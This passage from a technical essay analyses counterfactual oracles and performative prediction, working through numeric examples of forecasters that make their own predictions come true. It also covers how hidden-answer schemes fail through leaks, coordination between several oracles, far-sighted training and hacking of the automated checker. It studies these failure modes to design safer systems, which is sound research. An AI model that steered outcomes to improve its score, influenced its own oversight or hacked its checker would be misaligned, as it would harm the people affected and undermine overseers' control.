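The last row applies to the therapy chatbot. A model trained on gullible users' ratings and profiles could learn that encouragement scores well with them, and freezing the model would preserve what it had learned. Ratings from paid annotators would make targeting harder because, as Williams and colleagues note, a chatbot generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators.

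Protection from changed preferences also lasts only as long as the model stays frozen. Suppose the repaired recommender shows cat posts, and by chance some of them mention pandas favorably. Users' chance of clicking a panda post rises from 40% to 55%. The developers then train a new model on current users and freeze it. The new model predicts 55% for pandas and 50% for cats, so the next recommender switches to pandas. Neither recommender had an incentive to change users' opinions, but the first one's side effect on those opinions determined what the second one showed.

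## A forecaster scored only when nobody reads its answer

A published forecast can change the event it describes, just as a recommender's posts can change the opinions it is trying to predict. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of forecasting the fastest driving route. If enough drivers follow the forecast, the route becomes congested and the forecast turns out wrong. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a prediction that a company's stock will become worthless bankrupts the company.

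If developers score a forecaster on what happens after they publish its answer, it can gain from the answer's effect on the outcome. LawZero, a research organization that wants to build AI without goals of its own, compares this in *The Case for Scientist AI* to a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A counterfactual oracle can't gain this way as long as its scored answers stay hidden.

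### A firm that a forecast can ruin

Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether a firm will fail this year, and the firm fails with probability 0.3 if its lenders read no forecast or read "survives", and with probability 0.9 if they read "fails". The forecaster scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the score depends on what happens after publication, "fails" averages 0.9 and "survives" averages 0.7, so the forecaster predicts "fails". That forecast is usually right, but publishing it triples the firm's chance of failing.

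Asking for a probability instead of a single word doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the lenders react in proportion to the announced probability $p$, so that the firm's real chance of failing is

$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.$$

Only one forecast remains true after publication, 75%, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. To reward honesty, developers normally use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster that states the true probability. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty here is

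$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.3 - 0.2p^2.$$

Announcing a 75% chance of failure carries an expected penalty of 0.1875. Announcing certain failure carries a penalty of only 0.1, although the firm's real chance of failing is then 90%. The forecaster loses a little by exaggerating but gains more by making the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast would stay true after publication but a different forecast scores better.

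### Scoring the hidden answers

The oracle's reward is $I_E R$, which is zero unless an erasure, $E$, hides the answer. For $R$, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule $S(F,o)$, where $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer. With the squared penalty, the expected reward is

$$-P(E)\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\Big).$$

The variance measures how unpredictable $F$ is after an erasure. The oracle can't change it, because nobody reads the answer. Only the last term depends on $o$, and it is smallest when

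$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E],$$

the expected value of $F$ in a world where the answer stays hidden. For the firm, that is a 30% chance of failure. If the oracle has to answer in one word, "survives" earns 0.7 after an erasure and "fails" earns 0.3, so it says "survives". When lenders read that answer on another occasion, the firm's chance of failing stays at 0.3.

The probability of an erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. It does affect how many questions training takes. If the operators hide 1% of answers, they lose few useful ones, but the oracle needs about 100 questions for each scored example.

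The derivation also assumes that the oracle can't influence whether an erasure happens. Under the squared penalty, an answer that people read always scores zero, while a hidden answer scores zero at best and usually less. An oracle that could influence the random draw would therefore make sure people read its answers.

The design doesn't require an agent that maximizes reward. Armstrong (2019) reports in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a system that predicts the next item in a sequence can work the same way. The title *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the method in machine-learning terms. The system keeps learning while in use, but only from randomly chosen questions.

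### Drawing the oracle as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues drew the oracle's diagram as a *twin network*, which adds a second, hypothetical world to the actual one. Of the two worlds, the answer affects only the actual world, while the reward depends on the answer and the hypothetical world. So by the path test, the oracle has no control incentive on the actual world.

A twin network shows what the oracle should maximize, but operators can't observe a hypothetical world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a procedure that they could carry out. After a user submits a question, the operators flip a biased coin to choose between two modes:

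- *Read mode.* People read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not the answer proves correct. This cuts the arrows into the reward.
- *Reward mode.* Nobody reads the answer. Once the outcome is known, a machine compares the two and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the state of the world.

The oracle would gain from influencing the world only in reward mode, when nobody reads its answer and it therefore has no influence. In read mode it can influence the world, but every answer earns 0. The oracle also has to answer without knowing how the coin landed, because if it knew it was in read mode, it would have no reason to give a useful answer.

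The result depends on drawing a separate diagram for each mode. A single diagram of both modes, with the coin as an extra node, would need both the arrow from answer to state and the arrow from state to reward. The path test would then find a route from the answer through the state to the reward, even though the two arrows are never active at the same time.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's model of the world. When the oracle evaluates possible answers, its model assumes that people see a blank screen, although its real users can read every answer. But the oracle then has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed their reaction. Occasional real erasures would supply the missing data. The oracle might also learn from times when users received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them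 as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on the exact hypothetical world chosen and on how the trained model represents it internally. Nobody yet knows how to implement some of the safer hypotheticals.

### When hidden answers leak

Now suppose the firm's lenders read a supposedly hidden answer with probability $q$ before the firm's fate is settled. A staff member might look at the log, for example, or the operators might store the answer on a system that others can search. "Survives" still earns 0.7, because reading it changes nothing. "Fails" now earns

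$$0.3(1-q) + 0.9q = 0.3 + 0.6q,$$

which exceeds 0.7 once $q$ is greater than two thirds. The scoring rule is the same as before, but the oracle now has a reason to ruin the firm.

The two-thirds threshold falls when the outcome is harder to predict. If the firm's original chance of failing were 0.45 instead of 0.3, "survives" would earn 0.55 and "fails" would earn $0.45 + 0.45q$. The oracle would switch to "fails" once $q$ passed 22%.

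An oracle that gives probabilities has no such margin. With the proportional reaction from before, its best hidden forecast is

$$p = \frac{0.3(1-q)}{1-1.2q}$$

until this reaches 1. A 10% chance of a leak moves the forecast only from 30% to 30.7%, and a 50% chance moves it to 37.5%. Above about 78%, the oracle announces certain failure.

The answer to a long-range question has more time to leak. If there is a 5% chance each month that lenders read the hidden answer, and reading it at any point has the full effect, the chance that they have read it passes two thirds after 22 months. *Contest*, a call for questions to put to an oracle, requires the oracle to receive its score by the end of each episode. For a question about the distant future, the operators would need either a very long episode or an early estimate of the outcome. Using an estimate shortens the wait, but the oracle then learns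 to predict the estimate instead of the outcome.

If people read the answer only after the outcome is settled and the score is recorded, they can't change either, though they may still affect later questions. Reading it after the outcome is settled but before the score is recorded is riskier, because the answer could persuade a reader to alter the score.

An answer can also gain an undeserved score even if no human reads it. The automated checker still has to process it, and a flaw in the checker might let an unusual answer set its own score. Hiding answers makes this harder to notice because nobody inspects the ones that earn rewards. The operators could restrict answers to a number and have a very simple program calculate the score, but that would limit the questions they could ask.

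### Comparison with an adviser rated in advance

An approval-directed adviser avoids self-fulfilling predictions differently, by having its evaluator rate each possible answer before anyone acts on it. She bases the ratings on her own estimate of how likely the firm is to fail. If her estimate is 0.3, she gives "fails" 0.3 and "survives" 0.7, so the adviser says "survives". But she reads the adviser's reasoning before she rates the answers, and if that reasoning pushes her estimate above 0.5, she gives "fails" the higher rating.

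The table uses a leak probability of 0.8 and an evaluator whom the adviser can talk up to an estimate of 0.6:

| Arrangement | Score for "fails" | Score for "survives" | Answer chosen | Firm's chance of failing once lenders read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster scored after publication | 0.9 | 0.7 | Fails | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual oracle, no leaks | 0.3 | 0.7 | Survives | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual oracle, frequent leaks | 0.78 | 0.7 | Fails | 0.9 |
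| Adviser, evaluator keeps her own estimate | 0.3 | 0.7 | Survives | 0.3 |
| Adviser, evaluator persuaded | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | 0.9 |

The oracle is safer than the adviser if no answers leak and the evaluator is easy to persuade, but less safe if answers leak often and she keeps to her own estimate. If no answers leak and she keeps to her own estimate, the two schemes are equally safe.

The evaluator can also go wrong without being persuaded. If she rates each answer by how accurate she expects it to be after publication, she will correctly expect "fails" to be right 90% of the time and rate it higher. Like the prediction market in the loan task, she accurately forecasts a flawed score, so her rating has the same flaw. To avoid this, she has to estimate the firm's chances before publication, or judge whether publishing the answer would do any good.

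### When the answer describes the wrong world

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction can be wrong once users read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did read it, a company's profit was 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted value. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after people read the prediction.

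During training, the network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on answers that people read did not. A perfectly trained oracle would underestimate each company's profit by 30% of its original profit. For the company with an original profit of 6, a published prediction would have to be 10.5 to come true.

If the oracle published predictions for all 26 companies, each company's profit would rise by the same proportion. The predictions would not mislead an investor who only wanted to rank the companies, but they would mislead one deciding how much to pay for a share.

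Asking whether it will rain on a given day is safe in this respect, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Other questions are safe because publishing the answer has too small an effect to change which answer scores best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer when people read nothing is still the best when they read the oracle's answer. The question about the firm doesn't qualify, because "survives" scores best when lenders read nothing and "fails" scores best after publication. It would qualify if lenders who read "fails" raised the firm's chance of failing to only 0.6, because "survives" would still score higher, at 0.7.

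A user who wants a warning needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that a prediction about a future risk should prevent itself from coming true. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of failing if its engineers read no forecast or read "holds". If they read "fails", they reinforce it and the chance drops to 10%. A forecaster scored after the engineers read its answer has an expected score of 0.1 for "fails" and 0.2 for "holds", so it answers "holds", and the dam will probably fail. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its expected score is 0.8 for "fails" and 0.2 for "holds", and it gives the warning. The engineers then reinforce the dam, and the warning will probably turn out to be wrong.

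Whichever word the engineers read, the opposite is more likely to happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that there may be no correct forecast when predictions are self-defeating, but shows that a forecaster can sometimes give a correct one by making it conditional. Here, the forecaster could say that the dam has a 10% chance of failing if the engineers reinforce it and an 80% chance if they don't. Both figures stay correct after publication, as long as the forecast affects the dam only through that decision.

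The oracle is least useful when the event it is asked about happens only because someone reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try it only after an encouraging answer, nobody tries it when the answer is erased, and the checker has no result to score the answer against. The operators would have to commit to testing the treatment even when they never see the answer.

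### Forecasts that allow for their readers

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the counterfactual design's question has a false premise, because people who ask an oracle something intend to read the reply. For the firm, the counterfactual answer is a 30% chance of failure, but with the proportional reaction, lenders who read that answer raise the chance to 48%.

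An oracle could look for an answer that stays true after publication, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure becomes true. An oracle that picks one therefore sets the startup's chance of success, and Heitzig wants to remove that choice.

The proposal is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, the set is a range that starts at the probability if the oracle gave no answer. The oracle then calculates what the probability would be if it announced that figure, repeats the calculation with the new figure, and so on. For the firm, this gives 30%, 48%, 58.8% and so on, approaching 75%, so the oracle reports "30% to 75%". This result requires that a higher forecast never lowers the chance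 of failure, and that people's reaction to a range falls within the span of their reactions to the individual numbers in it.

For the startup, Heitzig assumes a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. From there the figures fall toward 10%, so under the same conditions the range is 10% to 40%. This range excludes 90%, although that forecast would also come true if announced. Heitzig describes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure but gives a wider range.

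A fixed rule prevents the oracle from choosing an answer for its effects, but the answer still has effects. Lenders who read "30% to 75%" may be more worried than those who read "30%". The counterfactual answer is less accurate for the firm than the self-consistent 75%, but it leads to a 48% chance of failure instead of 75%.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate the forecast from the decision to publish it. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never use the effects of its published forecasts to train it or to choose between versions of it. The predictor could still estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. A separate program would then choose what to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

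In LawZero's description, that program also withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much compared with releasing nothing. It would probably block the word "fails" in the example, since publishing it raises the firm's chance of failing from 0.3 to 0.9. This safeguard depends on the predictor's estimate of how lenders would react. If the predictor estimated that they would ignore the forecast, the comparison would show no added harm from releasing it.

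Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem. When operators publish a forecast, they see how people react to it, but not how people would have reacted to a different one. A counterfactual oracle has to predict only what happens when nobody reads its answer, and the operators observe that outcome after every successful erasure.

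## Unread forecasts with several forecasters and repeated questions

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from self-fulfilling predictions as long as nobody reads its scored answers before the scores are final. Its operators control who reads those answers, but not what other forecasters publish about the same firm in the meantime, and they can't undo what the oracle itself published last year. Either kind of publication can remove the oracle's advantage even if no scored answer leaks.

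Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes it easy to see the oracle's weak point, which is that it learns from labels the operators have to produce without any influence from it. Dai takes the random selection from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which the operators decide whether to label a question only after the system has answered it. If the system can't predict their decision, it can't give one kind of answer in training and another in use.

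A commenter on the post pointed out that other people may have the same idea. If they draw their random numbers separately, each oracle's labels are free of its own influence but can still be affected by the other oracles. The oracles then learn from one another's published answers and may eventually make manipulative predictions. When Dai asked for a specific example, the commenter offered only a sketch about stock prices, but the example of the failing firm can provide the numbers.

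### Two oracles and one firm

Suppose two companies each run an oracle, and each independently hides its oracle's answer 10% of the time. The firm fails with probability 0.9 if lenders read "fails" from either oracle, and with probability 0.3 otherwise.

If the other oracle says "fails", lenders read that answer 90% of the time, whether or not they can read mine. So when my oracle's answer is hidden, the firm fails with probability

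$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84.$$

The table shows how often each hidden answer is right:

| The other oracle says | Random draws | My "fails" | My "survives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Survives" | Separate or shared | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "Fails" | Separate | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| "Fails" | Shared | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With separate draws, each oracle scores best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to say "survives" or for both to say "fails". Each is right 70% of the time if both say "survives" and 84% of the time if both say "fails". When both say "fails", lenders read at least one of the forecasts on 99% of occasions, and the firm's chance of failing is about 89% instead of 30%.

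A diagram of either oracle alone would correctly show no control incentive on the firm, because neither oracle's scored answer affects the outcome. But each oracle is accurately describing a world that the other has damaged.

The bad pattern starts only if an oracle wrongly predicts failure often enough early in training, but the threshold is not high. If one oracle says "fails" on a fraction $m$ of similar questions, the firm's chance of failing when the other oracle's answer is hidden is $0.3 + 0.54m$. This chance exceeds one half once $m$ passes about 0.37, and the other oracle can then learn to say "fails" too. Hiding answers more often eliminates the bad pattern only if the companies hide at least two thirds of them.

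A shared random draw eliminates it however often answers are hidden. The two answers are always hidden together, so the firm's chance of failing is 0.3 on every scored question. But users then get no forecast on 10% of questions instead of 1%, and every company with an influential oracle has to take part.

The companies could keep separate draws and score an answer only when both answers are hidden. That gives the right labels, but on 1% of questions instead of 10%. With five oracles, only one question in 100,000 would be scored.

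### Asking a second oracle after an erasure

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, warns against a milder form of the same mistake. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict this. Its best answer is then $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1]$, the expected outcome when its own answer is erased, but the operators want $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$, the expected outcome when both answers are erased.

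In the example, this causes an error but no self-fulfilling spiral, because the second oracle answers only after the first answer has disappeared. Suppose the oracles give probabilities, and the firm's chance of failing is again $0.3 + 0.6p$ after lenders read a forecast of $p$. The second oracle earns a score only when both answers are hidden, so it forecasts 30%. Lenders read that forecast 90% of the time, and when they do, the firm's chance of failing rises to 48%. The first oracle's best answer is therefore $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.48$, or about 46%.

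A designer could also remove the other forecasters by extending the imagined blank screen of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* to every oracle's answers. But training data may not show whether a system has learned to do this, because, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes, different policies can fit the same historical data equally well. For example, a system that leaves out only its own answer would fit data from a time when only one oracle existed just as well as a system that leaves out every oracle's answers.

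### Stable forecasts that are still harmful

When two oracles with separate draws give probabilities at the same time, they have no safe pattern to settle into. If the other oracle's forecast is $p'$, my oracle's best hidden forecast is

$$0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9\,(0.3 + 0.6p') = 0.3 + 0.54p'.$$

If both start at 30% and keep retraining, they move to 46%, then 55%, and approach 65%. A single oracle would stay at 30%.

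Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general test for whether such a process settles down. They build a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is an upper bound on how far a change by forecaster $j$ can move forecaster $i$'s best response. Its *spectral radius* measures the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each pass through the network. If the radius is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point, which is not guaranteed in general when the radius is above 1. They also construct networks in which every learner that relies on local information accumulates losses in proportion to time, over a period that gets longer the closer the radius is to 1.

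For the two oracles, the matrix is

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.54 \\ 0.54 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros are there because each oracle's own scored answers are hidden. The spectral radius is 0.54, so the oracles converge. But the test doesn't identify the forecast they converge on, which here is more than twice as high as it should be. The test also assumes that best responses change smoothly. One-word answers jump from "survives" to "fails", which is why the earlier example can have two stable patterns.

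The matrix records who influences whom, which a single total would not. Suppose four forecasters form a ring in which each influences only the next, by a factor of 0.6. An older test that combines all the influences into one number gives 1.2, which doesn't guarantee convergence. The matrix's spectral radius is 0.6, so the process does converge.

Other work on several forecasters also focuses on stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which uses competing navigation apps as its example, defines stability over a whole history of joint forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* distinguishes equilibria in which no forecaster can do better on the current data from those in which no forecaster can do better even after allowing for its own effect on the data. Hidden scoring makes these the same within a single round, because an oracle's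 scored answer doesn't affect the outcome. The pattern in which both oracles say "fails" is an equilibrium of both kinds.

### When today's answer makes tomorrow's question easier

A single oracle can cause problems if its operators keep asking it related questions. Suppose a published forecast that a firm will fail starts a panic among lenders, and the next questions are about the firm's suppliers. In calm conditions, the best unread answer about a supplier is right 70% of the time. During the panic, nearly all the suppliers fail, so the best unread answer is right 95% of the time. The panic lasts for $n$ further rounds.

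Let $e$ be the chance that the operators hide an answer. If they hide the first one, saying "fails" instead of "survives" costs the oracle 0.4. If they publish it, with probability $1 - e$, "fails" adds 0.25 to the accuracy of each later answer, and the oracle collects this whenever that answer is hidden. An oracle trained on the undiscounted sum of its scores therefore prefers "fails" when

$$e\,\big(0.25\,n(1-e) - 0.4\big) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad 0.25\,n(1-e) > 0.4.$$

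With $e = 0.1$, two later rounds are enough. Hiding fewer answers doesn't help, because it reduces both the immediate loss and the later gain. Hiding half of the answers raises the number of later rounds needed to four. If training discounts later scores, two rounds are enough only when the discount factor is above about 0.92, though a factor of 0.64 would be enough if the panic never ended.

An oracle trained on each round separately compares 0.7 with 0.3 and outputs "survives", however long the panic would last. So hiding the answers protects the firm only if the optimization is also myopic.

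For simplicity, the example assumes that the panic has a fixed length and the same strength whether or not the firm fails, and that later answers neither prolong nor calm it. It also assumes that the oracle has all the numbers, whereas a real one would have to learn the effect in training.

Some evidence suggests that repeated predictions can change behavior enough to become more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played repeated rounds of a game based on Newcomb's problem, where a player takes either one box or two after an AI has predicted the choice. Some players faced an AI that always predicted two boxes. The AI never learned anything, but its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because the players adapted to it. An AI that always predicted one box showed no such improvement. In the standard version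 of the game, a player who expects the two-box prediction has good reason to take both, so the result may depend on the payoffs. The experiment still shows that accuracy can rise because forecasts influence people, rather than because the forecaster has any skill.

### Whether training really stops at the end of a round

The argument for training on each round alone assumes developers can tell when they are doing so. In the comments on Dai's post, the user Ofer described a learning algorithm that uses only the current round. It leaves the system unchanged after a correct answer and scrambles all the system's parameters after a wrong one. Over a long enough run, the systems that last are those whose behavior makes future rounds easy. With the numbers above, a system that keeps the panic going lasts an average of 20 scored rounds once the panic has begun, while a system in calm conditions lasts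 a little over three.

Christiano replied that this algorithm in effect optimizes total performance and ignores the boundaries between rounds. He said most common algorithms are known to converge at least roughly to optimizing each round separately. Dai wanted a way to tell the two kinds of algorithm apart without simulating them. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether training would be more likely to produce a policy if that policy led to high rewards in later rounds. Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to common algorithms, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary ones.

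Evan Hubinger, another commenter, described two ways developers could end up with a far-sighted oracle. They may choose a method that rewards success across rounds, such as training a population of systems and keeping the best. Or they may use ordinary training and get a far-sighted system anyway, because such systems are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted the second, since gradient descent should keep adjusting a system until it stopped sacrificing the current score for later ones. Hubinger answered that an agent that has learned to plan within a round may naturally keep planning beyond it, particularly in the real world, where rounds have no clear boundaries.

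### Other published criticisms

Dai thought it was wrong or misleading to call the oracle designs safe without qualification, and listed dangers that hiding the answers doesn't address. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training signal, and give answers that serve that future controller. If it can't predict human behavior exactly, it might in effect predict a humanlike agent with different values. It might also perform very badly while adjusting to changed conditions.

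Alex Turner objected to the assumption that a simple checker is secure, arguing that the checker is a physical system and that, even if it is hard to hack, the operators are still running something that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for hacking the checker, so the concern is whether training produces a system with the intended goal.

Dai's attempt to state that goal shows how demanding it is. One system might minimize the real distance between its answer and the label, while another minimizes the number the checker reports. They behave identically until one has a chance to hack the checker, so the operators can't tell them apart during training. Even the first system, which is the better one, might try to change the label. Dai concluded that the operators need an oracle that acts as though it had no influence on the label, even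 when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Hiding only 10% of answers also causes practical problems. Answers that people read score zero, so "survives" averages 0.07 and "fails" 0.03. "Survives" still scores higher, but by 0.04 instead of 0.4, and nine in ten scores carry no information. Operators can avoid this by skipping the training update for answers that people read. People also read most of an untrained oracle's answers, which is harder to fix. Training doesn't push the oracle toward harmful messages, but if it produced one by chance, hiding a tenth of its answers wouldn't protect readers.

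A more speculative objection is that oracles might cooperate by reasoning about each other. With separate draws, each could publish an answer that raises the other's score when the other's answer is hidden, expecting the other to reason the same way and do the same. They could do this even if neither cared about later rounds. A shared draw prevents this within a round, because nobody reads either answer when the oracles are being scored.

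### Which repairs the theory supports

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to hiding forecasts that affect outcomes. One is to change the scoring rule, but this works only in narrow cases. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, assuming the user can audit the forecaster. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that, when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, some rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the true probability after publication. Such a rule must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than equal errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can achieve this accuracy.

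The same paper supports a different repair, which is to hold the outcomes fixed while updating the forecast, then publish it and repeat. This leads to forecasts that remain true after publication, without the forecaster choosing among them for its own benefit. In the paper's example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Retraining that starts just below 60% settles at 10%, and retraining that starts just above 60% settles at 90%. The two oracles in the firm example already learn this way, and their starting point also determines whether the firm survives. Heitzig would instead select the forecast by a rule fixed in advance.

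Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of a forecast that falsifies itself, but they create a new opportunity to manipulate. Return to the dam from the previous section, and suppose that it has an 80% chance of failing if the engineers do nothing and a 40% chance if they reinforce it. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the engineers reinforce the dam, and the expected squared penalty is 0.24. A dishonest one reports 90% for reinforcement. The engineers do nothing, the penalty falls to 0.16, and nobody ever tests the false figure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and proposes two remedies:

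- *Pay the forecaster mainly for the user's benefit, with a small bonus for accuracy.* The forecaster then wants the engineers to choose well. But someone has to write down what the user values, and the forecaster now has a stake in the outcome.
- *Subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was.* Honesty and the lie would both score zero on average, so steering the engineers gains nothing. The estimate requires several outcomes following the same forecast, which a single dam can't provide.

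*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition instead. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the user toward a predictable outcome, which helps all forecasters equally. Suppose the engineers receive forecasts from two rivals and believe the more favorable figure for each option. If one forecaster lies about reinforcement and the other is honest, the engineers reinforce the dam. The liar's expected penalty is 0.49 and its rival's is 0.24, so the liar's expected score is −0.25.

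Hudson tested this on small simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but forecasts across all actions became much less accurate, and the benefit to the user stopped growing early. With competition, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. The proofs assume all forecasters have the same information.

Competition would not help the two oracles. If both predict "fails" and one switches to "survives", it will be right 16% of the time and the other 84%, so switching would lower its relative score. Relative scoring removes the reward for steering the world, but these oracles had no such reward to begin with. They need labels from a world that no oracle has influenced.

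### An adviser rated before publication

An evaluator who rates answers in advance can supply such labels by herself. Suppose each company replaces its oracle with an approval-directed adviser. The evaluator can estimate the firm's chance of failing if nobody published a forecast, and rate "fails" at 0.3 and "survives" at 0.7. She doesn't need the other company's cooperation, because her rating doesn't have to match an actual outcome. If she instead allows for the other adviser's published "fails", she correctly expects the firm to fail 90% of the time, and both patterns return.

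The table assumes that nobody persuades or misleads the evaluator, and that the panic lasts at least two more rounds:

| Setting | Counterfactual oracle | Adviser, if the evaluator leaves out all new forecasts | Adviser, if she allows for the other adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, separate draws | Either answer | Survives | Either answer |
| Two systems, shared draw | Survives | Survives | Either answer |
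| Repeated questions, each round trained alone | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Repeated questions, trained on the sum | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, the adviser has the same reason as the oracle to cause a panic. After a panic, the evaluator is more confident about the suppliers, and her ratings for the best answers rise from 0.7 to 0.95. With no hidden answers, answering "fails" loses 0.4 now and gains 0.25 in each later round, so two later rounds are again enough to outweigh the loss.

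But the evaluator can correct for this if she foresees the panic. With two later rounds, lowering her rating of "fails" by a little more than 0.1 makes "survives" the better choice. With ten, she would have to lower it by more than 2.1. The oracle's checker can't make this correction because it only compares an answer with what happened.
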